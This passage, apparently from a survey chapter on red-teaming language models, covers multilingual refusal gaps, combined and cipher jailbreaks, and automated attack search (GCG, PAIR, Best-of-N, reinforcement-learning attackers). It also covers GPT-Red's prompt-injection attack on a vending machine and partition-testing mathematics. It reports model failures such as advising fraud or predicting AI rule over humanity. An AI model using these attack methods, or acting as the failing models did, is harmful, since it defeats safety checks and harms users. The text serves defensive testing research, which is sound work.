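Translation is a natural test of mismatched generalisation, because models learn many languages in pretraining while safety work concentrates on English and a few others. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text online, but 43.9% in languages with little, such as Khmer and Yoruba. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, similarly found that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages.

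A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer might fail to represent the harm internally, or it might represent the harm and answer anyway. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues recorded the models' internal activations on harmful and harmless requests in ten widely used languages. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and scaled the result to length one, which gives a direction v. A new request x with activations h(x) then has a harmfulness score s(x) = h(x)·v. In rarer languages this score still separated harmful from harmless requests, but harmful requests scored lower than in the widely used languages and so reached the range associated with refusal less often. Adding more of v to the activations restored many refusals.

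In these models, then, the knowledge had generalised but the refusals had not. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* reports a similar result for unfamiliar jailbreaks. Models trained to refuse did much better when researchers sampled several answers and kept the best, which suggests the models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it consistently.

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still fail to give a harmful answer. For three of the models in *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), most replies in Somali were incoherent, off-topic or otherwise unscorable. Broomfield and colleagues found that models understood fewer than 3% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions they received as images, and attacks of this kind succeeded less often than the same attacks in English. These results fit the hypothesis, which applies only where a model has the capability,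 but they mean judging by refusal rates alone exaggerates the danger.

The two measures can differ widely. In Aziz and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 refused only 32.5% of harmful requests in the rarer languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports a different test, in which the same family of models gave harmful answers to 4.3% of requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 1.6% in English. The languages, requests and judges differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an analyst should still check which measure a study used.

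### Combining attacks

Wei and colleagues got their best results by combining attacks, and Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) also tested a combined attack in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They argue that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training, only makes a model's existing refusals more likely, so the training will not carry over to unfamiliar attacks. They attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. They report that success rose from 14.3% with individual methods to 71.4% with the combination.

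Those percentages represent one and five out of seven categories of harm. Shida and colleagues prepared ten prompts per category but do not say how many had to succeed for a category to count. The table was the only element they report testing alone. The table and confidence rating together reached five categories, and adding the persona did not increase that number.

The result is also weak evidence for mismatched generalisation, although Shida and colleagues say it supports that explanation. The table presents harmful text as teaching material, and their paper lists educational pretexts under competing objectives. They explain the result by saying that several tasks at once overload the model's reasoning and leave too little for judging safety. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) proposes this kind of overload as an alternative to mismatched generalisation, after finding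 that complex invented codes weakened a model's other abilities as well as its safety.

If overload weakens refusals, adding an equally demanding task that is common in safety training should also weaken them. If unfamiliarity is the cause, adding that task should not weaken refusals, and training on a few unfamiliar combinations should strengthen refusals on others. Shida and colleagues ran neither test. They also had no comparison model trained without reinforcement learning, so they cannot tell whether reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

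Researchers who study models' internals disagree about whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), detectors trained on some types of attack often did worse than guessing on a type they had not seen. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found consistent internal patterns across seven methods and five models. Wei and colleagues' hypotheses could be true in either case, because they describe how training leaves a weakness, not which parts of the network are involved.

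### Predictions that failed

Some predictions of this kind have been wrong. Broomfield and colleagues expected translated text to get past safety training more easily, and for most models it did. GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 10% in English to 24% in Welsh. But two Gemini 1.5 models gave no harmful answers to the Welsh and Tamil text attacks, though they gave a few in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that safety training in 43 languages also carried over to 16 others left out of training.

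The effects of safety training can also spread across subjects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models at OpenAI identically except for 5% of the computation. For that 5%, one model was trained on conversations about health and rewarded for traits such as truthfulness. That model then did better than the other on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. An analyst therefore can't assume that training on health will improve only answers about health. However, good behaviour that carries over to a new subject may still not carry over to a disguised request.

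There are theoretical reasons to expect some mismatch to persist. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, studied a simple control problem in which a matrix Q describes the task and K(Q) is the best controller for it. The Lipschitz constant of K, which is the largest possible value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖, measures how sharply the best controller can change between similar tasks. Under certain conditions, requiring the controller to withstand disturbances can increase this constant by an arbitrarily large factor, and a function that changes more sharply is generally harder to learn from examples. In experiments with a simulated drone and a language-model agent handling customer records, copying a safe teacher was about as easy as copying an unsafe one on the training tasks, but considerably harder on new ones. The proof covers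 only linear systems, so it is only an analogy for language models, and the evidence about them comes from the experiment.

Newer evidence on competing objectives is mixed. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' safety gains lasted through later helpfulness training, whereas earlier research had found that further training easily undoes safety training. But the models did not learn to be both safe and helpful in any order of training, even though the training data contained examples of how to be both.

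Other predictions failed because developers changed the training. In 2023, GPT-4 could not reliably read ROT13, a simple code that shifts each letter thirteen places. Wei and colleagues suggested that a later model might learn to, which would give attackers another way to disguise harmful requests. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example in which its o1 model decodes a harmful ROT13 request, reasons about the company's safety rules and refuses. OpenAI had taught o1 the text of those rules and trained it to reason about them before answering, whereas Wei and colleagues had assumed a model that learns to refuse from examples. OpenAI chose the example, though it also reports that the method generalised well to unfamiliar situations. It has since changed its approach again, and according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), it trained GPT-5 Thinking with a focus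 on whether the output is safe, instead of training it to refuse. An analyst would need a new prediction of how an attack on the wording of refusals would affect such a model.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models with reasoning switched on translated coded requests into plain English, and that the code was then not enough to defeat their safety training. The code still got past separate filters that screen for harmful text. Wei and colleagues had predicted this weakness too, arguing that a filter less capable than the model it protects will miss whatever only the model can read.

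## Searching for prompts that cause failures

Prompt search can also find failures that nobody predicted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) breaks most search methods down into the same four repeating steps: propose inputs, score the results, select the best, and update how new inputs are proposed.

For the email assistant, a tester might write twenty emails, each meant to make the assistant send a message. The test system records whether the assistant ignored the request, repeated it in the summary, drafted a message or sent one. If the assistant sent nothing, the tester keeps the emails that led to a draft and writes twenty variations on them.

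### What the tester has to supply

Someone has to choose the goals of a search. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) started from 159 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark. Its search could find new ways to get a model to answer those requests, but it could not find kinds of harm that were missing from the list.

The search also needs a judge to score each output, and it will move towards whatever scores well, including outputs the judge wrongly scores highly. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write attacks, with another language model as judge. The attacker often answered the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt that would make the target answer it. The researchers therefore gave a score of zero to any prompt formatted like an answer, for example with code blocks or numbered lists.

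The search also depends on how finely the judge scores. If every attempt fails and the judge reports only success or failure, there is no basis for choosing which attempts to build on. Bullwinkel and colleagues' judge instead scored how closely a reply matched the request, how harmful it was and how much detail it gave, so an attempt that partly succeeded could still guide the next one.

Finally, the tester chooses how many queries to send to the target. If each attempt has an independent chance p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 attempts and 63% for 10,000. A tester who makes few attempts will usually miss such a failure, even with the right goal and a perfect judge.

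The methods a tester can use depend on their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between full access to the model's weights, access to its outputs with their probabilities, and access to the output text alone. Most users of a commercial chatbot can see only the output text.

### People and language models as attackers

People can search for failures by hand with no more access than an ordinary user has. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), based on 28 interviews with people who tested early chatbots, describes this work as a manual team effort by people who meant no harm and wanted to find the models' limits. Their strategies included rhetoric, fiction and imagined worlds. People can also change their goal when they notice something odd, which a program with a fixed judge cannot do. The main drawback is the time it takes. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large-scale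 human testing is expensive and testers vary in skill, but that experts still routinely outperformed automated attacks.

A second language model can write the prompts. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model held conversations with another to draw out offensive replies. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers describe several later versions in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026). In PAIR, the attacking model reads the target's reply and revises its prompt. TAP develops several revisions at once and drops the weak ones, and Crescendo starts with a harmless conversation and escalates gradually. All of them need only text access to the models. Each attempt requires one call to the attacker, one to the target, and usually a third to a judge.

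Seeing the target's replies helps an attacker a lot. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) had one OpenAI model attack another, either through independent attempts or by revising its attack after each result. For the same number of queries, the sequential attacks succeeded more often, especially when there were many queries. The choice of attacker also matters, because willingness to write harmful prompts is not enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models without safety training did not automatically attack well.

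### Calculating a better prompt

The best-known way to calculate a prompt from a model's weights is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The tester picks a target text t, such as the start of a compliant answer, and adds a string of tokens x to the request. The program then tries to reduce

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | c, x, t₁…tᵢ₋₁),

where c is the rest of the input and p is the probability the model gives to each token of the target text. L is small when the model is likely to produce that text. At each step, the program uses the gradient, which estimates how L would respond to a change in each token, to choose candidate replacements. It tests these on the model and keeps the one that reduces L the most.

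According to Nasr and colleagues, optimising a 20-token string takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. They consider current gradient methods unreliable because text cannot change by tiny amounts as an image can, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. However, Dheekonda and colleagues note that strings found by this kind of search can also work on other families of models. A tester could therefore search on an open model and try the result on a closed one.

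### Evolution and reinforcement learning

Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts. In each generation, a program alters or combines some of them, scores the results and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues used a language model to suggest the alterations, which keeps the prompts readable. The tester needs only the target's text output and a score, but must run the target on every prompt in every generation.

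Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. In a common version called GRPO, the attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and a judge gives each one a reward r. The attacker's weights then change according to

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes attacks with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose one attack in a group of sixteen succeeds and scores 1, while the others fail and score 0. The success gets an A of nearly 4 and each failure gets about −0.25, so one rare success can change the attacker considerably. If all sixteen fail, every A is zero and the group provides no training signal.

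The tester can query the target through an ordinary interface, but needs the attacker's weights and the hardware to train it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) used 36,864 attacks per training run and one data-centre GPU for each job. This initial training takes a lot of computation, but the trained attacker can then write attacks for new goals without starting again.

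### Best-of-N

Best-of-N is the simplest automated search, because it leaves out the last step of the loop. Hughes and colleagues took a harmful request, randomly scrambled characters, changed capitalization and added noise, then sent the result to the model. They repeated this with new random changes until the model gave a harmful answer or they had made N attempts. The method needs only text access, and it also worked on images and speech with other random changes.

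With 10,000 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models in 2024. With 100 attempts, it succeeded on 50% and 41%, and the GPT-4o run cost $9. Random changes also worked much better than repeating the same request. But when the researchers sent successful prompts again, only about 20% of the replies were harmful, so a prompt often succeeded by chance rather than because its wording reliably worked.

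Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate S after N attempts roughly followed −log S = aN^(−b), where a and b are constants for each model. Plotting −log S against N on logarithmic scales gives a straight line, so they could use the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000. Their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

The success rate keeps rising slowly because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that half of the requests have a one-in-20 chance of success per attempt, and the other half have a one-in-10,000 chance. After 100 attempts on each request, the search has succeeded on nearly all of the easy requests and almost none of the hard ones, so the overall success rate is about 50%. After 10,000 attempts, it has succeeded on about 63% of the hard ones, and the overall rate is about 82%. A real set of requests has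 many levels of difficulty, and their distribution determines the shape of the curve.

Researchers disagree about that distribution. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues for a distribution with fewer extremely hard requests. This would mean that success follows no fixed power law and the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale. Using open models with three to nine billion parameters, Biroli fitted this distribution to results from up to 100 attempts and used it to predict results at 10,000.

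Hughes and colleagues' own data give Biroli some support. Their power law consistently predicted too little attack success on the models that were easiest to break, which is what would happen if the curve steepens. A developer who extrapolates a straight line from a small test may therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

### Many versions of one failure

A search that rewards only success tends to find the same kind of attack repeatedly. Under GRPO with this reward, a new attack that works and a near copy of an earlier one both score 1. Once one kind of attack works, the attacker writes more of that kind, and each success makes that kind more likely. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in searches that select prompts by a single harmfulness score.

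Tava measured this in three training runs. For each harmful request b, the attacker wrote eight attacks. A separate program turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and d(b) was the average distance between pairs of attacks. The share of diversity that remained after training was

Σ d(b) after training / Σ d(b) before training.

After 24 updates to the attacker, this was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs, while success on the first attempt against the original target rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points. Diversity did not fall steadily, and in two runs it first rose well above its starting level. Tava chose the stopping point after seeing that diversity had fallen, so the final figures are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. Distance in meaning is also only a rough guide to what a tester wants to know, because two attacks can read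 very differently and exploit the same weakness.

Tava tried to reproduce a finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose attackers had also lost diversity. They tested two existing techniques for keeping a model's outputs varied during this kind of training, but neither solved the problem.

One remedy is to keep an archive with a separate place for each kind of attack. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses a grid with categories of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. Each cell holds the highest-scoring attack of its kind, so even a mediocre attack is kept if its cell would otherwise be empty. The share of cells filled is called coverage. Rainbow Teaming, an influential method from 2024, works similarly.

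The archive can preserve only differences along the dimensions its designers chose for the grid. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) found that the successful prompts from one archive-based method still relied heavily on historical scenarios. Adding personas, such as a political strategist, produced a wider range of strategies. Personas of ordinary users, without the archive method, gave more varied prompts but fewer successes. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies an archive to agents that use tools, warns that a well-filled grid does not prove the attacks are diverse, so it also compares their wording, their meaning and the actions they lead to.

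Another remedy is to change the target. *Active Attacks* (2025) periodically trains the target to refuse the attacks found so far. Those attacks then stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find new ones. Models trained on the resulting attacks blocked over 99% of attacks from several red-teaming methods, compared with 79% to 89% for models trained on attacks from a search that rewarded novelty. Wallace and colleagues used many targets at once. Their attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies against a single model, but against nine it learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

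Diversity also affects how testers should report results. A thousand successful prompts may exploit the same weakness, so one repair might stop them all. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) reports the number of unique attacks among 1,024 as well as the success rate. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each attack in its archive with a strategy and an encoding, so developers can group related failures before repairing them.

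### Searching for kinds of ordinary request

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of request instead of individual prompts. In this Anthropic Fellows Program project, they look for rare failures that are likely to happen once a model has many users. They argue that fixed test sets are too small to catch such failures, and that optimised prompts are so specific that real users are unlikely to type them.

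A category is a description in plain language, such as "requests in Chinese that ask about family roles." To keep the categories realistic, the researchers collected 1.4 million public user queries and had a language model describe the features of each. They used the queries and descriptions to train one model that writes categories and another that writes queries to fit a category. For each principle the target model should follow, they trained a judge to score how badly a reply violates it. A category's score is the average of the judge's scores over 16 queries.

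They tested seven models against 12 principles taken from an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The principles include not being sexist, not supporting illegal activity and not claiming a human life history. Two algorithms search for categories with high scores.

*Category-Level RL* (CRL) uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes categories. The model that writes queries stays fixed, so training cannot push the queries towards strange wording designed to fool the target.

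*Query-Category Iteration* (QCI) keeps the five highest-scoring queries found so far. A language model describes what they have in common, and that description becomes the new category. The algorithm then tries queries that share only some of those features, along with queries from random categories, and again keeps the best five. Fifteen of these searches run in parallel.

The baseline draws categories at random and keeps the highest-scoring one, a little like waiting for users to run into failures. Each method could send up to 102,400 queries to the target, enough for the baseline to try 6,400 categories. The table shows the average score of the best category for GPT-4.1 Mini. Higher scores mean worse violations, and scores are comparable only within a row.

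| Principle | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advocacy of AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No support for illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both algorithms also beat random sampling on these principles for three other models, and on all 12 principles for Llama 3.1 8B. QCI needed fewer queries to find good categories, but CRL often ended with slightly higher scores. CRL did so by adding more and more features to a category, sometimes ten or more. Its queries became more alike as the search went on, though less so than in a search that optimises a single prompt.

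Some of the highest-scoring categories consisted of users plainly asking for abuse. To find less obvious failures, Rahn and colleagues ran searches in which any query that asked too directly for bad behaviour got the lowest score. These turned up some surprising results:

- GPT-4.1 Mini recommended improvised blades, lockpicks and home-made alcohol to users who wanted a list of prison survival tools.
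- Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud and disguising stolen cars when users wanted ideas for a "grey market" car business, a term for trade that is unofficial but legal.
- Claude Sonnet 4 answered requests for funny names for women's courses with sexist stereotypes.
- Llama 3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule or eliminate humanity when users asked about the distant future.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku warned of "aggressive migrants" when users asked in Russian about the disadvantages of Paris.
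- Gemma 3 12B explained how to break into a wireless network to users who said they had forgotten the password.

Some findings are less clear. Claude Sonnet 4 also described a childhood in China as its own when users asked in Chinese for a chatty essay on the Spring Festival. This violates the principle about life history, but someone who wants a chatty essay might be happy with an invented narrator.

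A search for single prompts could have found one question about prison tools that produced a bad answer, but the developer would have had little reason to think that anyone would ever type such an oddly specific sentence. The category shows that many ordinary wordings have the same effect. If one request in a million fell into such a category and a third of those went wrong, a service that answers 100 million requests a day would produce about 33 of these failures daily. A real estimate would require the category's share of actual traffic and the proportion of its queries that fail, which Rahn and colleagues' scores do not provide.

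Categories can also suggest why a model fails. Questions about future technology were far more likely to produce talk of AI supremacy when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Removing features from a category generally reduced the violations. Rahn and colleagues suspect that developers train models on separate datasets for different purposes, and that the models learn accidental associations between a format or language and a way of answering. An analyst could test this by predicting other combinations that should fail.

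### How far automation has come

Software can now automate much of the setup for a search. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode built an agent that takes a goal in plain language, picks from more than 45 attack methods, runs them and writes a report. They say this reduces weeks of work to hours. Its attacks on Meta's Llama Scout reached a success rate of about 85% without anyone writing code.

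Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-Red to write attacks, using about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. They rewarded GPT-Red for successful prompt injections and other attacks, and rewarded the target models for resisting the attacks and completing their tasks. GPT-Red got no reward for an attack that changed parts of the system a real attacker could not reach.

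The researchers then gave GPT-Red scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more of them than the human contestants had. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the machine to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancelled another customer's order.

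These results show that a machine can write attack text better than people can once someone has chosen the goal and where the text will go. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. GPT-Red's success rate in the contest scenarios fell below 4% against GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had trained that model on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

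AI agents can also improve the search algorithms themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 algorithms related to GCG and let it write, test and revise new ones. The target was an open OpenAI model that screens text for safety. The best existing algorithm got 47.5% of a set of unseen harmful requests past this model, and the agent's best got 80% past with the same computing budget. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. On a related task, an agent that started with only GCG and an internet connection reached a best L of 2.12, much worse than the 0.12 reached by an agent with the full library.

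## When informed testing beats random testing

Software engineers have long disagreed about whether it is worthwhile to work out where a program might fail before testing it. A 1978 book recommended random testing for a program's final tests, but a 1979 textbook called it probably the poorest method. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) describes how this disagreement led researchers to compare random and informed testing mathematically.

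In random testing, the tester usually draws inputs independently from the operational distribution, the mix of inputs a system receives in use. In partition testing, the tester divides all possible inputs into non-overlapping classes and tests each class. For the email assistant, the classes might be plain messages, messages with attachments, forwarded threads and calendar invitations.

Design analysis goes further than partition testing because it gives a reason to expect failures in particular classes. The formulas below apply to tests chosen before seeing any results, so they describe only the start of a prompt search.

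### The chance of finding a failure

Let θ be the failure rate, the chance that a randomly drawn input causes a failure. As with repeated attempts in a prompt search, the chance that n random tests find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)^n.

In partition testing, each class i has its own failure rate θᵢ and receives nᵢ tests. Multiplying the chances that every test passes in each class gives

1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^(nᵢ).

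Suppose users send 100 equally common categories of request. The system fails on 20% of requests in one category and never fails in the others, so θ is 0.2%. The tester can run 100 tests.

| How the tester uses 100 tests | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| At random | 18% |
| One in each category | 20% |
| Ten in each of ten shortlisted categories, including the right one | 89% |
| Ten in each of ten shortlisted categories, without the right one | 0% |

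Dividing the requests into categories makes little difference by itself. The shortlist helps a lot, but only if it contains the right category. If r is the probability that it does, the overall chance of finding a failure is 0.89r, which beats random testing when r is more than about 20%. Ten categories picked at random would include the right one 10% of the time, so the analyst's shortlist has to include it about twice as often as chance.

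A narrower shortlist is riskier. A tester who spends all 100 tests on one category will almost certainly find the failure if the analyst chose the right category. But to beat random testing, the analyst would have to choose correctly 18% of the time, 18 times as often as chance would.

Weissman's figures suggest that skilled analysts can guess more accurately than the example requires. In his typical project, testers confirmed between one in eight and one in four of the suspected flaws they checked, whereas each category on the ten-item shortlist needs only about a one in 50 chance of being right. But his systems contained many flaws, and the single flaw in the example is harder to guess.

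### Why partitioning alone helps so little

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos published simulations that surprised many software testers. They compared partition testing, with one test in each of 25 or 50 input classes, with the same number of random tests. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9%. Partition testing did only slightly better, even though these conditions seem to suit it. On average, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 classes.

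In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) compared random and partition testing in a model, varying the number of classes, the failure rates and the number of tests per class. In this model, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

They also worked out the worst case for random testing when all classes are equally common and each gets one test, in which every input in one class fails and no others do. With K classes and K tests, partition testing is certain to find the failure, while random testing misses it with probability (1 − 1/K)^K, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as K grows. Random testing is therefore still about 63% as effective as partition testing.

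In Hamlet and Taylor's comparison, partition testing found a failure 68% of the time and random testing 58%. When they made the classes with high failure rates much less common in use, the figures became 71% and 48%. Making the classes more uniform, so that their inputs succeeded or failed together, had little effect. They concluded that partitioning helps when it directs more tests to places where failures are likely, which requires some idea of where those places are.

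They proposed "suspicion testing", which means running extra tests on code that an inexperienced programmer wrote, that has failed before, that changed late in the project, or that makes a designer uneasy. Weissman's list of places to look for flaws serves the same purpose.

Nair, James and colleagues (1998) argue in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* that some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that if each class gets at least one test, the chance of finding a failure is at least the highest failure rate of any class, however rare that class is in use. If every calendar invitation makes the email assistant fail, one test with an invitation will reveal the failure, even if users receive only one invitation per thousand emails.

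A tester who doesn't know where the failures are can still safely divide the inputs into classes by giving each class tests in proportion to its size. The chance that all n tests pass is then the nth power of the weighted geometric mean of the classes' pass rates, while in random testing it is the nth power of their weighted arithmetic mean. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so the proportional method is always at least as likely to find a failure. Chen and colleagues report a proof that no other way of allocating tests has this guarantee for every program. The gain is small, however, averaging about 7.5% over random testing in one study of published programs with planted errors.

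Testers can do better than random testing if they know something about how failing inputs are distributed. Failing inputs often lie close together, so a tester can choose each new input to be as far as possible from those that have already passed. Chen and colleagues report that this method cut the number of tests needed to find the first failure by up to half, with a clear reduction in nine of twelve programs. In the other three, the failing inputs were scattered and the method helped little.

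### How much analysis is worth paying for

These comparisons give both methods the same number of tests, but analysis also takes time that the tester could spend on more random tests. In the worked example, the correct shortlist gives an 89% chance of success, which random testing would need about 1,115 tests to match. If the shortlist is right only half the time, the overall chance falls to 45%, which random testing reaches with about 295 tests. The analysis is then worthwhile only if it takes less time than 195 extra tests. Running those tests is little work when a program can send prompts and score the answers for a few cents, but it could be a lot if a person has to read every answer or if each test means setting up a separate copy of a mail server.

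Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how much time analysis can take before random testing becomes more efficient. They assume an ideal analyst who can divide the inputs into k classes so that one test shows whether a class fails. The analyst tests each class once, in random order, and each test takes c units of time, compared with one unit for a random test. The goal is to reach classes that together contain a share x of all inputs.

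The analyst needs about xk tests, which take cxk units of time. After n random tests, a class containing a share p of the inputs is still untested with probability of about e^(−np). It therefore adds pe^(−np) to the expected untested share. This amount is never more than 1/(en), whatever the value of p, so all k classes together add at most k/(en). Random testing can thus bring the untested share down to 1 − x in at most k/(e(1 − x)) tests. It is expected to finish sooner than the analyst whenever

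c > 1 / (ex(1 − x)).

For x = 90%, the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, an analysed test has to take less than 41 milliseconds. For x = 99%, the limit is about 37. But when Böhme and Paul simulated four ways of dividing up the inputs, random testing had overtaken the analyst in all four by the time c reached 7. Real analysts would do worse than the ideal one because they would test some classes twice and miss others.

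The result is very different when the goal is to find as many errors as possible and the errors are in rare classes. In one simulation, most of the 1,000 classes each contained less than a millionth of the inputs, and rarer classes were more likely to fail. Random testing found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The analyst could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many errors as random testing.

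Böhme and Paul also propose a hybrid. The tester starts with random tests and records how long it takes to reach each new class. When the expected wait for the next one exceeds c, the time an analysed test takes relative to a random one, the tester switches to analysis. With k equal classes, the expected wait after reaching j of them is 1/(1 − j/k) random tests, so the tester switches when j reaches about k(1 − 1/c). If an analysed test takes five times as long as a random one, the tester switches after reaching 80% of the classes. In the simulations, the hybrid generally did about as well as the better of the two methods or beat both.

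Testers of the email assistant could likewise start by running varied ordinary mail through it, then turn to its design assumptions once new kinds of failure became rare. It would be hard to calculate exactly when to switch, because that depends on recognising when a test has reached a new class, and there is no agreed list of classes for a language model. *CART* (2026), a red-teaming tool for language models, also starts broadly, by scanning categories of risk. It then returns more often to those with recent failures or high scores, whereas Böhme and Paul's hybrid moves on to untested classes. Returning to failures helps to show how far a known weakness extends, but it may miss weaknesses in neglected categories.

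### Finding more failures without making the system more reliable

So far, success has meant finding failures. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) instead judge testing by how often a program will fail after the developer has repaired whatever testing found. They compare debug testing, which looks for inputs likely to fail, with operational testing, which imitates ordinary use.

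Suppose that a program has several weaknesses, each of which the developer can remove with one repair. In use, weakness i causes a failure with probability qᵢ per input. A debug test reveals it with probability dᵢ. After T tests, the expected failure rate in use is

Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T

for debug testing, and

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T

for operational testing. Each term is the harm a weakness does to reliability multiplied by the chance that all T tests missed it. If debug testing is better at revealing every weakness, it also leaves a more reliable program. The trouble comes when it is much better at revealing rare weaknesses but worse at revealing common ones.

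For example, suppose one weakness causes failures in 1% of uses and 100 others each cause failures in 0.001% of uses, so the program starts with a failure rate of 1.1%. Each debug test has a 0.1% chance of revealing any given weakness, common or rare. The formulas give these results after 100 tests.

| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one failure | over 99.9% | 67% |
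| Average number of weaknesses repaired | 9.6 | 0.7 |
| Expected failure rate afterwards | 1.00% | 0.47% |

Debug testing leads to 13 times as many repairs as operational testing, but the program still fails about twice as often afterward. Nearly all the repairs fix weaknesses that users would hardly ever encounter. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which testing keeps producing apparent successes but does almost no good.

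The choice of measure can also change which method looks better. In another of their examples, one large weakness causes failures in 1% of uses, and five small ones each cause failures in 0.1%. With six tests, one kind of debug testing has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 9% for operational testing. It also leaves a slightly lower expected failure rate, 1.24% against 1.44%. But it has only a 4.1% chance of getting the rate down to 1%, compared with 5.8% for operational testing. Meeting that target requires repairing either the large weakness or all five small ones, and debug testing usually finds only some of the small ones.

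These calculations treat all failures as equally harmful. Frankl and colleagues suggest applying them separately to each level of severity, because a rare failure that empties a user's account may deserve more attention than a common one that misspells a name. Debug testing may also be the only practical way to find extremely rare failures, although it cannot show how reliable the program is afterwards.

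Operational testing can estimate reliability, because the share of tests that fail is an estimate of how often the system will fail in use. A targeted test gives no such estimate directly. In the earlier example with 100 categories, a correct shortlist would produce two failures in 100 tests on average, which is ten times the true failure rate of 0.2%. The tester can correct for this by weighting each class by how common it is. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2026 replication study of ways to choose tests for code models, uses the standard formula

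estimated failure rate = Σ (Nᵢ/N)(sᵢ/nᵢ),

where Nᵢ/N is the share of all inputs in class i, and sᵢ is the number of failures in nᵢ tests. This requires at least one test in every class. A tester who uses the shortlist learns nothing about the other 90 categories, and Hamlet and Taylor warn against treating a lack of failures in such tests as a sign of reliability.

### Which assumptions hold for language models

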